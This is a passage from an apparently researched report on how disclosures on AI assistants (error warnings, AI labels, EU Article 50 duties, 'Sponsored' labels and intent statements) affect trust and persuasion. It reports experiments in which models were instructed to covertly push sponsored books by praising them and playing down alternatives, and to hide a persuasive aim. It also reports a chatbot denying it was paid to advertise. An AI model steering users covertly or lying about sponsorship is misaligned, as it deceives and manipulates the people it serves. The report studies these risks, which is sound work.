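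Social pressure to follow advice is probably weaker when it comes from an AI assistant than from a person. A program has no income to lose and is hard to insult by doubting its honesty. Most people also use an assistant alone, and the recorded doctor, who may be the closest human comparison, did not make people more likely to follow the advice. But privacy did not remove the pressure in the dice experiments, where 59% of people choosing in private took the worse die after a disclosure, compared with 15% without one. Some users also feel attached to their assistant, and an operator could recreate the panhandler effect by explaining that commissions keep the service free.

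The benefit of letting advisers refuse a conflict might carry over best to AI assistants, because operators can choose whether to take sponsors' money. If they had to disclose that money, some might decline it. However, the researchers in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments guaranteed that every disclosure was true, while users who read that an assistant has no sponsors can rely only on the operator's claim.

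## Warnings about mistakes and labels that say AI

Two kinds of notice are common on AI products. A fallibility warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", is a reminder that the assistant may be wrong. An AI label marks a text, an image or a conversation partner as artificial. Neither notice shows users who profits from an answer, and operators can add either without giving up any income.

### A disclaimer and two alternatives

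Bo and colleagues compared a fallibility warning with two other ways of making people more careful. Each of 400 American crowdworkers answered two difficult logic questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in each of two photographed jars. They first answered alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

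One group received plain advice with an explanation. Another saw the same advice with a disclaimer after every answer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The third group's advice used colours to show uncertainty. GPT-4o assigns a probability to each word or word fragment it writes, and the researchers marked those below about 61% in pink and those below about 37% in red. The last group read advice that supported an answer without stating it. For the jars, it left out the final calculation.

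The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer.

| Form of advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

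Overreliance was lower with all three aids, although the disclaimer's effect was only at the edge of statistical significance. The disclaimer was the only aid that significantly improved the ratio between the two rates of switching. That result could easily be luck, because it was the only significant one among the 12 comparisons of this ratio that Bo and colleagues made with the plain-advice group, across the three aids, the two tasks and several definitions of reliance. Final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between groups. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it, and would have reached 62.1% if people had always kept their own answer when it was right and switched when the advice was right.

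None of the aids clearly improved people's use of advice about the jars. People with plain advice followed 80% of the helpful suggestions and 61% of the unhelpful ones, where following means moving more than halfway towards the advice. With the disclaimer, they followed 74% and 53%, differences small enough to be due to chance. People who had to do the last calculation themselves followed 45% of each, so the extra work made them less likely to follow both helpful and unhelpful advice.

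Participants also judged their own decisions poorly. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they had decided correctly. Of the individual groups, only the highlighting group showed this pattern with statistical clarity. The disclaimer group did better in one respect, since people who followed wrong advice gained less confidence than those who followed right advice.

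All three aids made the advice seem less helpful. An operator that chooses features by users' ratings would therefore have a reason to leave the aids out.

### Why a constant warning cannot sort answers

How much a notice should change a user's mind depends on how much more often it appears on wrong answers than on right ones:

$$\text{odds answer is right, given the notice} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{notice} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{notice} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

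A warning that appears on every answer is as common on correct answers as on wrong ones, so seeing it does not change the odds that a particular answer is wrong. It can correct a user's belief that the assistant never makes mistakes, but it cannot help anyone decide which answers to reject.

A notice that appears only on some answers can help users judge which answers are more likely to be wrong. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the assistant was right on 80, including only 8 of the 20 about shopping. A notice on just the shopping answers would appear on 10% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. A user who saw it should lower their estimate of the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 40%, and a user who did not see it should raise theirs to 90%.

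If a constant warning carries no information about individual answers, the disclaimer may have seemed to help on the logic questions because it prompted people to use judgement they already had. They could check an answer by working through the logic question, but they could not see all the beans in the photographs of jars. Bo and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the advice on the jars was also longer and more detailed, which could account for the difference. If the explanation is right, warnings should do little for shopping advice, because a user who stops to think about a recommended flight still cannot see the flights the assistant left out.

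Other studies of general warnings are mostly discouraging. A review by Blanchard and colleagues describes an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. A warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not detectably change how the students used its advice. The warning that Spearing and colleagues tested made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims still influenced them just as much. The sycophancy warning that Ibrahim and colleagues tested failed in the same way.

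Bo and colleagues cite an exception, a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance. Students working through a problem, like people answering logic questions, may be well placed to act on a reminder.

### Uncertainty stated answer by answer

An assistant can give users more information by telling them how sure it is of each answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that this helps when the wording matches the model's internal probability.

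Highlighting individual words is a cruder version of the same idea. A model may assign similar probabilities to "large" and "big" even when it has little uncertainty about the fact, or assign a high probability to a false date. Participants in Bo's experiment knew that the colours meant uncertainty, but the researchers did not tell them that the colours came from word probabilities. A participant who thought a red word marked a doubtful claim could easily have looked for errors in the wrong place.

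Highlighting has reduced overreliance in some other experiments, including one on information search that Bo and colleagues cite. Blanchard and colleagues also point to explicit statements that an assistant has no data on a question, but they doubt that organisations' assistants would give such statements unprompted. This problem is as much commercial as technical, since an operator may not want its assistant to say it has no data while a competitor's answers confidently.

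Putting warnings on some answers also changes how users see the answers without warnings. This is desirable when the warnings match the mistakes, as in the shopping example. But a system that marks only factual doubt would leave a factually correct sponsored recommendation unmarked. Users who had learned to rely on the warnings might then trust that recommendation more than if the system had no warnings.

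### Labels on chatbots

Someone who opens ChatGPT normally knows that it is an AI system. Even when Jones and colleagues did not identify the adviser, nearly everyone who talked to the assistant guessed that it was an AI, so most of them would have learned nothing new from an AI label.

A label that says AI is more useful when people could mistake a program for a person, as in a customer-service chat under a human name. A customer who knows they are talking to a program may share less or ask for a member of staff. But the label doesn't show whether the program's answer about refunds is correct or what the operator has told it to promote. Researchers have tested statements of intent separately for that purpose.

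### Labels on articles and posts

Readers often do not know who or what wrote an article or post, so an AI label can tell them something new. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether such a label makes readers harder to persuade. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

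The message raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support after reading differed by 0.11 points between people shown the AI label and people shown no label. Given the margin of error, the label could have had a small effect, but it is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the message's influence. Readers had noticed the label, since 94.6% of those shown it believed that an AI wrote the message. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate readers thought the message was.

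This result may not generalise far, for two reasons. The label described the author as an *expert* AI model, so it was a recommendation as well as a disclosure. The researchers also chose subjects on which few people have firm views and had the model argue from evidence and expert endorsement, a style whose persuasiveness may depend less on who is speaking. The message did move older readers about 3 points less under the AI label than under the human one.

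In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. Half of them saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". These readers rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the other half did, and were slightly less interested in the policy. The label did not significantly affect their support for the policy or their general concern about misinformation.

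Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because they used volunteers instead of random samples. The label's wording and the setting could matter too. A reader may be more surprised to find ChatGPT's name under what looks like a BBC article than to learn that an expert AI model wrote an argument about college sports.

Some readers in Wang's experiment first saw a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. The results imply that the label carried a penalty of roughly 0.08 points among these readers and 0.24 among the others. Only about half of the British public knew much about generative AI in mid-2024, so the penalty may well be smaller today.

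*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes similarly mixed results. In one experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when an AI was the named author than when a human was. In another, people considered an AI source less competent but rated its advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Labels seem to lower people's opinion of a text or its source more readily than they change what people believe or do.

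In both main experiments, the text was the same with and without the label, so any loss of perceived accuracy was a reaction to the stated authorship. Neither experiment tested whether a label helps readers tell true articles from false ones.

### Labels on a person's work

An AI label on someone's work can also lower others' trust in that person. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments on people and organisations that used AI, including supervisors, professors, analysts and investment funds. Those that disclosed it were trusted less than those that did not. This happened whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and with different wordings. The effect was smaller among people who liked technology and considered AI accurate, but it did not disappear. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to a sense that using AI for such work is not quite legitimate.

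Being exposed by someone else reduced trust even more than disclosing AI use did, so whether disclosure preserves more trust than silence depends on the risk of discovery. Suppose a consultant would lose 10 points of a client's trust by disclosing and 20 by being found out. Keeping quiet would then lose less trust on average if the chance of discovery was below one half. Readers may see labels mainly on the work of honest people, and trust those people less for disclosing.

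### What European law requires

The European Union now requires several kinds of AI label. Article 50 of its AI Act, available in full on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, contains four duties:

- Companies that provide conversational AI systems must make sure people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect its origin.
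- Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits must inform the people concerned.
- Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial. The same applies to AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, delayed other parts of the Act. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, explains that the rules on high-risk systems moved to 2 December 2027, while the substance of the transparency duties stayed the same. The law postponed only one Article 50 duty, the one requiring machine-readable marks. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add them, according to the European Commission's *Transparency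 obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. That date has passed, so all four duties now apply, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The exception for obvious cases is narrow. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, rule it out for chatbots open to a general public that includes children and people who know little about AI. ChatGPT therefore needs a notice even though most of its users would learn nothing from it. A mention in the terms and conditions does not count. One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough, but the guidelines call for reminders in riskier settings, such as financial or health advice.

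The guidelines come closest to the question of motive where they cover AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as bookings and purchases. An agent must disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for. A hotel would then know which traveller an agent represents, but Article 50 does not require the agent to tell the traveller about a commission from the hotel.

In its guidelines, the European Commission expects the notice on conversational systems to help people "calibrate their trust in the content". That is too optimistic for an AI assistant, because the notice is the same on right and wrong answers. The notice is much better suited to preventing impersonation and fraud, which the guidelines also mention.

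### When a label can inform

A label can help users judge an answer only if it gives them new information that varies with the answer's quality. An AI label on a familiar chatbot does neither, because users already know it is an AI and the label is the same on every answer. On an article of unknown origin, the label is new information, but it helps readers judge quality only if AI-written articles are more or less accurate than the others they might see. Accurate statements of uncertainty can be both new to users and related to the quality of the answer.

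Notices that fail the second condition may also lose their effect over time. Habituation is responding less to something after seeing it repeatedly, and alarm fatigue is learning to ignore warnings because they usually turn out to be unfounded. A user who checks every answer will find an average of one error in five checks if the assistant is right 80% of the time, but only one in 50 if it is right 98% of the time. A constant warning therefore becomes easier to ignore as the assistant improves, even though the remaining errors may be just as serious.

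The European Commission warns against "banner blindness", and Bo and colleagues doubt that their disclaimer would keep working in long-term use. They suggest varying the wording or showing the disclaimer only where errors are common. Their experiment could not measure habituation, because each participant saw the disclaimer only four times. Frequent chatbot users relied on the advice about as much as other participants did. This gives no sign that experience had made them careless, but it doesn't show whether the disclaimer still affected them. In Gallegos's experiment, prior experience with AI made no difference to the label's effect, but the label had hardly any effect that could wear off.

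Labels on some content may also make people trust unlabelled content more. Suppose AI writes 30 of every 100 posts in a feed and 24 of those carry a label. Only 6 of the 76 unlabelled posts then come from AI, so readers who assume that a person wrote an unlabelled post are right 92% of the time. They would mistake the other six for human writing, and those six may include the posts whose makers had most reason to hide their origin. Article 50 allows some AI posts to go unlabelled, since it exempts reviewed text and people who publish for personal, non-professional reasons.

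Wang and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. Gallegos's results are some evidence against it. When the message had no label, 39% of readers thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Most readers therefore did not take a missing label as a sign of human authorship. The unlabelled message was also no more persuasive than the one with the AI label. But each person read only one message, in 2024, when few texts carried such labels. Readers who see labels every day may draw stronger conclusions when one is missing.

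## Sponsored labels and statements of intent in AI conversations

A sponsored label marks an item that someone has paid to promote. An intent disclosure is a statement of what the operator has told the assistant to get the user to believe or do. Both give users information about motive that they probably didn't have, which fallibility warnings and AI labels don't. A sponsored label can also be attached to a single recommendation, so in principle it could help users distinguish advice influenced by payment from other advice.

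### An assistant that sells books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report two experiments that tested a sponsored label. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles, and promised to send it to them. A random fifth of the books each person saw counted as sponsored, although no publisher had paid anything.

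One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Everyone else talked to an assistant that suggested five books at a time, one of them sponsored. Each person's assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. In one of the assistant's four versions, it put the sponsored book first but showed the catalogue's neutral descriptions. In the other three, the system prompt included an instruction to persuade people to choose the sponsored book.

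| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade without arousing suspicion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

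The researchers asked people who had noticed bias which books the assistant had favoured. The detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

Replacing the search page with a conversation made little difference on its own to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, and the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% could be chance. That share more than doubled when the models were told to persuade. The five models did not differ significantly.

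The prompts for the two undisclosed persuasion versions also told the model that participants had consented to being deceived. The results therefore show how persuasive these models can be when they have permission, but are weaker evidence of how readily the models would do the same for an ordinary shop.

Secrecy reduced the assistant's influence. When instructed to avoid suspicion, it wrote descriptions of more similar length and personalised its pitch less. In that condition, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book, still well above the 26.8% who did so when the descriptions were neutral. Most people who missed the steering noticed no bias at all. When people did notice bias, about two-thirds of the books they named were sponsored, even under covert persuasion.

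### Playing down the alternatives

The best predictor of whether a person chose a sponsored book was whether the assistant hedged about the other books, for instance by adding caveats or warnings. People were 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant hedged only about the others than when it hedged equally about both. The difference was 19 points for flat, perfunctory descriptions of the other books and 12 points for linking the sponsored book to the person's own tastes. The assistant praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, and praise did not distinguish the conversations in which people chose one.

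These are correlations, because the models' tactics depended on how each conversation went. Praise was so common that few conversations lacked it, so its own effect, which may have been large, is hard to estimate.

If hedging works, it would help explain why a label on the sponsored book offers weak protection. Suppose a reader would enjoy all five books equally, at 7 out of 10, but the assistant's descriptions lead them to expect an 8 from the sponsored book and a 5 from each of the others. A reader who sees the label and subtracts the one point that the praise added will still prefer the sponsored book, by 7 to 5, because nothing shows them that the other four descriptions were skewed too.

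The same problem would arise with flights. A traveller can give less weight to an assistant's praise for the sponsor's airline, but may still believe its remark that the other airline's connection is "a little tight".

### How much the label did

In the labelled version, participants read in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and each promoted book carried a "Sponsored" label. The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower than in the unlabelled version. That difference has a standard error of 3.5 points, which gives a rough 95% interval of:

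$$-5.7 \pm 1.96 \times 3.5 \;\approx\; -12.6 \text{ to } +1.2$$

The label may therefore have had no effect, or it may have reduced the share by as much as 12 or 13 points. Salvi and colleagues report a wider interval, from −15.2 to +3.8 points, because they made ten comparisons and corrected for the greater risk of a false positive. They chose the sample size to detect differences of about 10 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 5 or 6 points.

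Persuasion by the assistant raised the share of users choosing a sponsored book by about 34 percentage points compared with neutral descriptions. The best estimate is that the label removed about a sixth of that increase, but the rough interval suggests it could have removed a little over a third, which would be a useful reduction. The finding that labels "do not significantly reduce persuasion" is accurate, but it doesn't mean that they have no effect.

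The comparison is also weak because the two versions came from separate experiments. The experiment with the unlabelled version ran from 19 to 26 January 2026, and the one with the labelled version ran from 9 to 11 February. Recruitment and the task were the same, but the researchers did not randomly assign participants to one version or the other. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February. If that news made participants warier of sponsored recommendations, the label would look more effective than it was.

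The labelled and covert versions ran in the same experiment, so this comparison is cleaner. The share of people persuaded was 14.8 percentage points higher with the labelled version than with the covert one. An operator that has to label its promotions could therefore gain more from open, forceful persuasion than it would have gained from subtle, covert persuasion.

The assistant did not push noticeably harder when its promotions carried a label, unlike the human advisers in the experiments with coins and houses. It used the various sales tactics almost identically in the two versions, except that it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality, much as readers of the sponsored blog post took payment as a sign of expertise. But these models had no chance to learn from their sales. An operator that kept whichever version of the assistant sold most under the label might get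 a different result.

### Whether readers noticed, and what they lost

It is unclear how many people saw the label, because the survey asked whether they had noticed any *bias* in the recommendations. In the labelled group, 39.9% said yes, but someone who had seen every label might still have said no because they considered an openly sponsored recommendation to be just advertising. The detection score of 35.1% therefore probably understates how many people saw the labels. It may better indicate how many connected the label with the quality of the advice.

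Salvi and colleagues think people registered that a book was sponsored but did not use that fact when they read the assistant's arguments for it. As evidence, they cite a choice that participants made twice, between keeping their book and taking a dollar. After the experiment, the researchers explained the persuasion, identified the sponsored books and let participants choose again. The share keeping the book fell by 5.0 percentage points in the labelled group and 5.2 in the unlabelled one. If the label had already conveyed everything in the explanation, the explanation should have had less effect on the labelled group.

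That result is suggestive, but it depends on few people. In the labelled group of 400, 23 people gave up their book and 3 went the other way. The explanation also came from researchers who described the experiment as a study of manipulation, a stronger message than any shop would print on a label.

A person could see the label, discount the praise and still reasonably want a sponsored book, since the researchers picked these books at random from those that matched the request, and the whole catalogue came from lists of readers' favourites. But across all participants, a random fifth of books should not be much more popular than the rest, so most of the increase in sponsored choices over the neutral assistant reflects steering. That increase was nearly 29 points even with the label.

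Being steered probably did each person little harm. People who had been steered were as confident in their choice as everyone else and kept their book about as often. But in every group between 61% and 70% preferred the dollar to the book, so few people cared much about the book they had picked. The researchers had also asked participants not to look the books up online. A shopper facing a $750 difference between two flights would have more reason to take a label seriously, and could check the price.

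### Small labels and lower trust

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, tested a less prominent label. They told 179 Americans that the study was about a chatbot's personality, and had them spend about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. For about two-thirds of participants, the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, worked products into its answers, on average nearly eight times per conversation. Half of this group also saw a small "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner of each reply that contained an ad. Clicking it opened a window that listed the products and explained why the person was seeing them.

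About half of the people who had the disclosure link (49.15%) didn't notice it. The paper's introduction gives this as the share who noticed no ads, but the detailed count is of people who missed the disclosure. Most people in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One participant saw two online course providers named and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular.

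Only three or four people clicked on the link, while about 18 asked the chatbot about the ads or tried to get rid of them in conversation. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Since users seem more likely to ask than to click, an operator that labels its ads also has to make sure its assistant answers questions about them truthfully.

With GPT-4o, participants rated the chatbot with unlabelled ads more credible and helpful than the one with no ads. Some mistook product links for references. The labelled version scored lower than the unlabelled one, and people given the labelled version tended to be more sceptical. Right after the tasks, though, they rated it above the version with no ads on both qualities. The harshest comments came after the survey began asking about advertising. Each group had only about 30 people, and both models are now old,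 so these rankings are tentative.

Other experiments also find that disclosure lowers trust. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Qin, Lin and Zhang, in which an advertising disclosure reduced users' trust in the AI even when they had explicitly asked for the product, because the AI seemed less neutral.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes an assistant's manipulative tactics. People who used it trusted the assistant's good intentions much less than a control group did (average ratings of 3.51 versus 5.02). Their ratings of its advice stayed lower even after both groups learned the assistant's real incentive. Trust in AI in general fell in both groups, and the belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used the interface.

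This drop in trust improves calibration if it applies to the assistant that manipulated people and to the kind of advice it distorted. But participants in that experiment also became warier of assistants they had not used, some of which might deserve more trust. A sponsored label could also worsen calibration if it made users doubt an assistant's ordinary answers while they kept buying what it promoted. No experiment has yet measured a single label's effects on both trust in ordinary answers and purchases of promoted products.

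### What people say about ads

Surveys show that people are aware of the risk. The market research company Zappi surveyed 1,000 American users of AI assistants in May 2026 for *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain*. A third worried that answers would become biased towards advertisers, 28% that ads would be hard to tell from real answers, and 27% that commercial interests would influence recommendations. Only 13% had no major concerns.

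The same people were fairly tolerant of ads in AI assistants. Of those on free plans, 60% said they would stay if their assistant had ads, 17% would pay to avoid them and 17% would switch to an assistant without them. Of all respondents, 82% said that ads in AI assistants would feel at least as trustworthy as those in Google Search, and half said they would probably look into a product after seeing a relevant ad.

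People have good reason to worry about telling ads from answers, since only 22.3% of those whom Salvi's unlabelled assistant tried to persuade noticed any bias. But the survey offers little evidence that people who worry about bias will protect themselves from it. Someone who dislikes sponsored advice may still follow a sponsored recommendation because the reasons given for it sound good. In Salvi's labelled group, more than half of people chose a sponsored book.

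People's stated plans may also be a poor guide to how advertising will affect an operator's income. If the 17% who said they would switch did so, advertising would clearly hurt the operator. But Zappi presents the answers as a rough guide to sentiment, not a forecast. The answers also describe reactions to ads in general, and users can't react to advertising's influence on an answer if they don't notice it.

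### Disclosing the chatbot's instructions

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested an intent disclosure on 1,500 British adults in late July 2026. Each person rated one of 60 policies on a 100-point scale, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated the policy again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence without telling them that this was its goal. All participants read that the conversation came from "a campaign promoting this policy".

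The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three notices:

- The control group saw no notice about the chatbot.
- A second group saw a card before the conversation, for at least ten seconds, which said that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot. A banner repeated this throughout.
- A third group saw the same card with more information. It said, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", and named the position it would argue for. It also said that the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim, described the kinds of evidence it would use and quoted part of its system prompt. The banner repeated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

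The chatbot received no information about which notice people had seen, so it could not adapt to it.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the intent disclosure. The AI label therefore made no meaningful difference, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of those who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, so few had overlooked it. But 98% to 99% of people in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, with or without the label. Almost a third of the control group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

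The intent disclosure reduced persuasion by about 6.8 points after statistical adjustment, with a 95% interval from roughly 4.4 to 9.2. People who saw it were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them. They reported arguing more with the chatbot in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. They were not significantly angrier, and they stayed in the conversation, writing slightly more messages on average than the control group.

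### What the halved shift measures

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinion change with ratings that had no consequences for participants. People who had just read that a chatbot was trying to change their opinion may not have wanted to admit that it succeeded, which could explain part of the difference. The study also had no group that rated the policy twice without a conversation. If ratings tend to rise a little without one, the chatbot's influence was smaller than these figures in every group, and the disclosure removed more than half of it.

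The disclosure stated the aim, quoted the instructions and revealed that the chatbot was meant to hide its purpose, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the three. The last may have mattered a great deal, because it gave people a reason to think the campaign was dishonest as well as partisan. A shop whose assistant openly promotes products would have no such concealment to disclose.

The disclosure halved the chatbot's influence, but this does not show that it helped people judge the chatbot's arguments. Policy questions seldom have an agreed right answer, and the experiment did not test whether people became better at rejecting weak evidence in particular. The estimates showed less persuasion on all 60 policies, although the statistical method makes such consistency more likely by pulling the estimates for individual policies towards the average. If this pattern is roughly right,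 the disclosure made people more resistant whatever the chatbot was arguing for, including any positions that the evidence supported well.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise this trade-off, since disclosure would also reduce the influence of chatbots that governments might want to use to inform people about public problems. People who saw the intent disclosure also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. Campaigns therefore have good reason to avoid voluntary disclosure or to describe their aims in gentler words. The researchers conclude that intent disclosures would need to be binding and open to audit. They suggest modelling them on the EU's political advertising rules, which require advertisements to name their sponsors.

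### Why the two results differ

The sponsored label reduced the assistant's influence over book choices by about a sixth, while the intent disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence over political attitudes by about half.

| | Book experiments | Policy experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and labels on those products | Statement that the chatbot had instructions to change the person's opinion, with part of the instructions |
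| Task | Choose one of the books the assistant suggested | Rate a policy again after a conversation |
| Influence without disclosure | 34 points above the neutral assistant | 12.6 points |
| Influence with disclosure | 29 points above the neutral assistant | 6.3 points |
| Participants | American ebook readers | British adults |
| Dates | January and February 2026 | July 2026 |

The gap looks smaller when measured in standard deviations of people's responses. The intent disclosure had an effect of 0.25, and the sponsored label had an effect of about 0.12, with a margin of error that reaches 0.26. The share of influence removed seems more relevant to whether a disclosure protects people, and on that measure the results differ by more than chance would easily explain.

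One possible reason is that a choice is harder to shift than a rating. A label might halve the appeal that the assistant's pitch had added to the sponsored book and still leave it the favourite. A standard model of choice makes it possible to check this. If the sponsored book has an advantage *a* over each of the four others, the chance that someone chooses it is:

$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a} + 4}$$

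The neutral assistant's 26.8% corresponds to an advantage of 0.38, and the persuasive assistant's 61.2% to 1.84. If the label had removed half the difference, the advantage would have been 1.11 and about 43% of people would have chosen the sponsored book. The actual figure was 55.5%, and the lower end of its margin of error was 50.6%, so this explanation doesn't account for the gap, at least if people chose in roughly this way.

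**The content of the disclosure** is a better candidate explanation. "Sponsored" describes a product, so readers have to infer that the assistant's arguments are part of the promotion. The intent disclosure said this directly. In the policy experiment, a card stating the chatbot's aim halved persuasion, while an equally prominent card without the aim had no effect. The researchers assigned the cards at random, so including the aim must have caused the difference. However, they compared the intent disclosure with an AI label, whereas Salvi's participants had read that the chatbot would promote some products, which partly discloses its intent.

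In the sycophancy experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a warning that plainly described the bias lowered trust in the chatbot but not its influence, perhaps because it described a tendency instead of a deliberate aim, or because the users welcomed the conclusion. This is evidence against relying on content alone. A second warning described how flattery could affect the user, and neither warning made people feel less understood. A basic AI label changed none of people's perceptions of the chatbot.

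**How noticeable the disclosure was** could matter as well. Participants had to spend ten seconds on the card before they could start the policy conversation. The book labels were visible throughout, but covers, descriptions and the assistant's messages could draw attention away from them, and Tang's link in the corner was easy to miss. The AI label in the policy experiment shows that prominence alone has no effect when a notice contains no new information, but a notice that does contain new information could still need to be prominent to have an effect.

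The difference between shopping and politics probably contributes. People in the policy experiment had already given an opinion, so they could resist persuasion by keeping it. People choosing a book had asked for help because they had no choice of their own, and the same assistant described every alternative. In the human experiments too, disclosure had the least effect on people who had no better alternative. Shoppers may also regard promotion as normal in a shop, whereas a political campaign that hides its purpose seems more sinister. If this explanation is right, even a full statement of intent would protect shoppers less than it protected people talking about policy.

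Sample and timing are weaker explanations. Both research teams recruited through the same online panel, Prolific. By July, people had had months to get used to the idea of ads in assistants, but the chatbot still moved the control group by 12.6 points, so participants had not become hard to persuade in general. Timing matters more for the label's estimated effect, because the comparison group took part two weeks before the group that saw the label.

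The content of the disclosure is the best-supported explanation, because it is the only one that a randomised comparison tested directly. The advantage of a statement of intent over a sponsored label in shopping is still an inference. A direct test would give some of Salvi's book buyers the usual label and others a card saying, "This assistant has instructions to make you choose the sponsored book and to play down the rest." The words "play down the rest" could matter most, because they would give people a reason to distrust the assistant's criticism of the other books as well as its praise of the sponsored one.

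Even with the more successful disclosure, people moved about 6 points closer to the chatbot's position, and people using the labelled bookseller still made sponsored choices at twice the rate of those using the neutral assistant. Both effects of disclosure could also fade with repetition, because each participant saw the disclosure in only one session.

### Ads kept apart from the answer

Neither experiment tested the arrangement that OpenAI describes for ChatGPT, in which a labelled ad appears below an answer that the advertiser cannot influence. In Salvi's experiments, the same assistant gave the advice and made the sales pitch. The closest version used neutral descriptions, and putting the sponsored book first raised its share to 26.8%, compared with the 20% expected by chance. But that version had no label, and the sponsored book was one of the assistant's own suggestions.

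*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to a separate ad. The researchers added a short ad to an otherwise unchanged answer in 258 conversations, placing it before the answer, at one of two points inside it, or after it. Participants compared these versions in pairs, with and without a "Sponsored" label. They tended to prefer versions in which the ad was less visible. When the ad was labelled, their preferred position moved towards the end of the answer.

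A label may therefore encourage operators to separate ads from advice, if they care about what users prefer. But an ad at the end may get less attention, which gives advertisers a reason to object. Ai and colleagues asked people to choose which ad they would be more likely to click, but did not observe actual clicks or purchases. They also found that AI models are poor substitutes for people in this kind of test. Even the most consistent of the eight models tested reversed about a quarter of its judgements when the two versions swapped places.

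If the answer is independent, labelling a separate ad is easier, because the user only needs to recognise the ad and can trust the answer as much as before. But the label looks the same even if the operator has also skewed the answer. A user who sees "Sponsored" on an ad below a list of flights could take it to mean that nobody has paid to influence the list.

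## Protections other than labels

A label leaves the advice unchanged and relies on the user to correct for any bias in it. Other protections change the advice, help users test it, put legal duties on the operator, or change who pays. Researchers have tested only a few of these, mostly on AI models without human users.

### Keeping the adviser apart from the seller

An operator can try to keep advertising out of everything the model reads or learns from. OpenAI says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and its chat model normally doesn't receive them.

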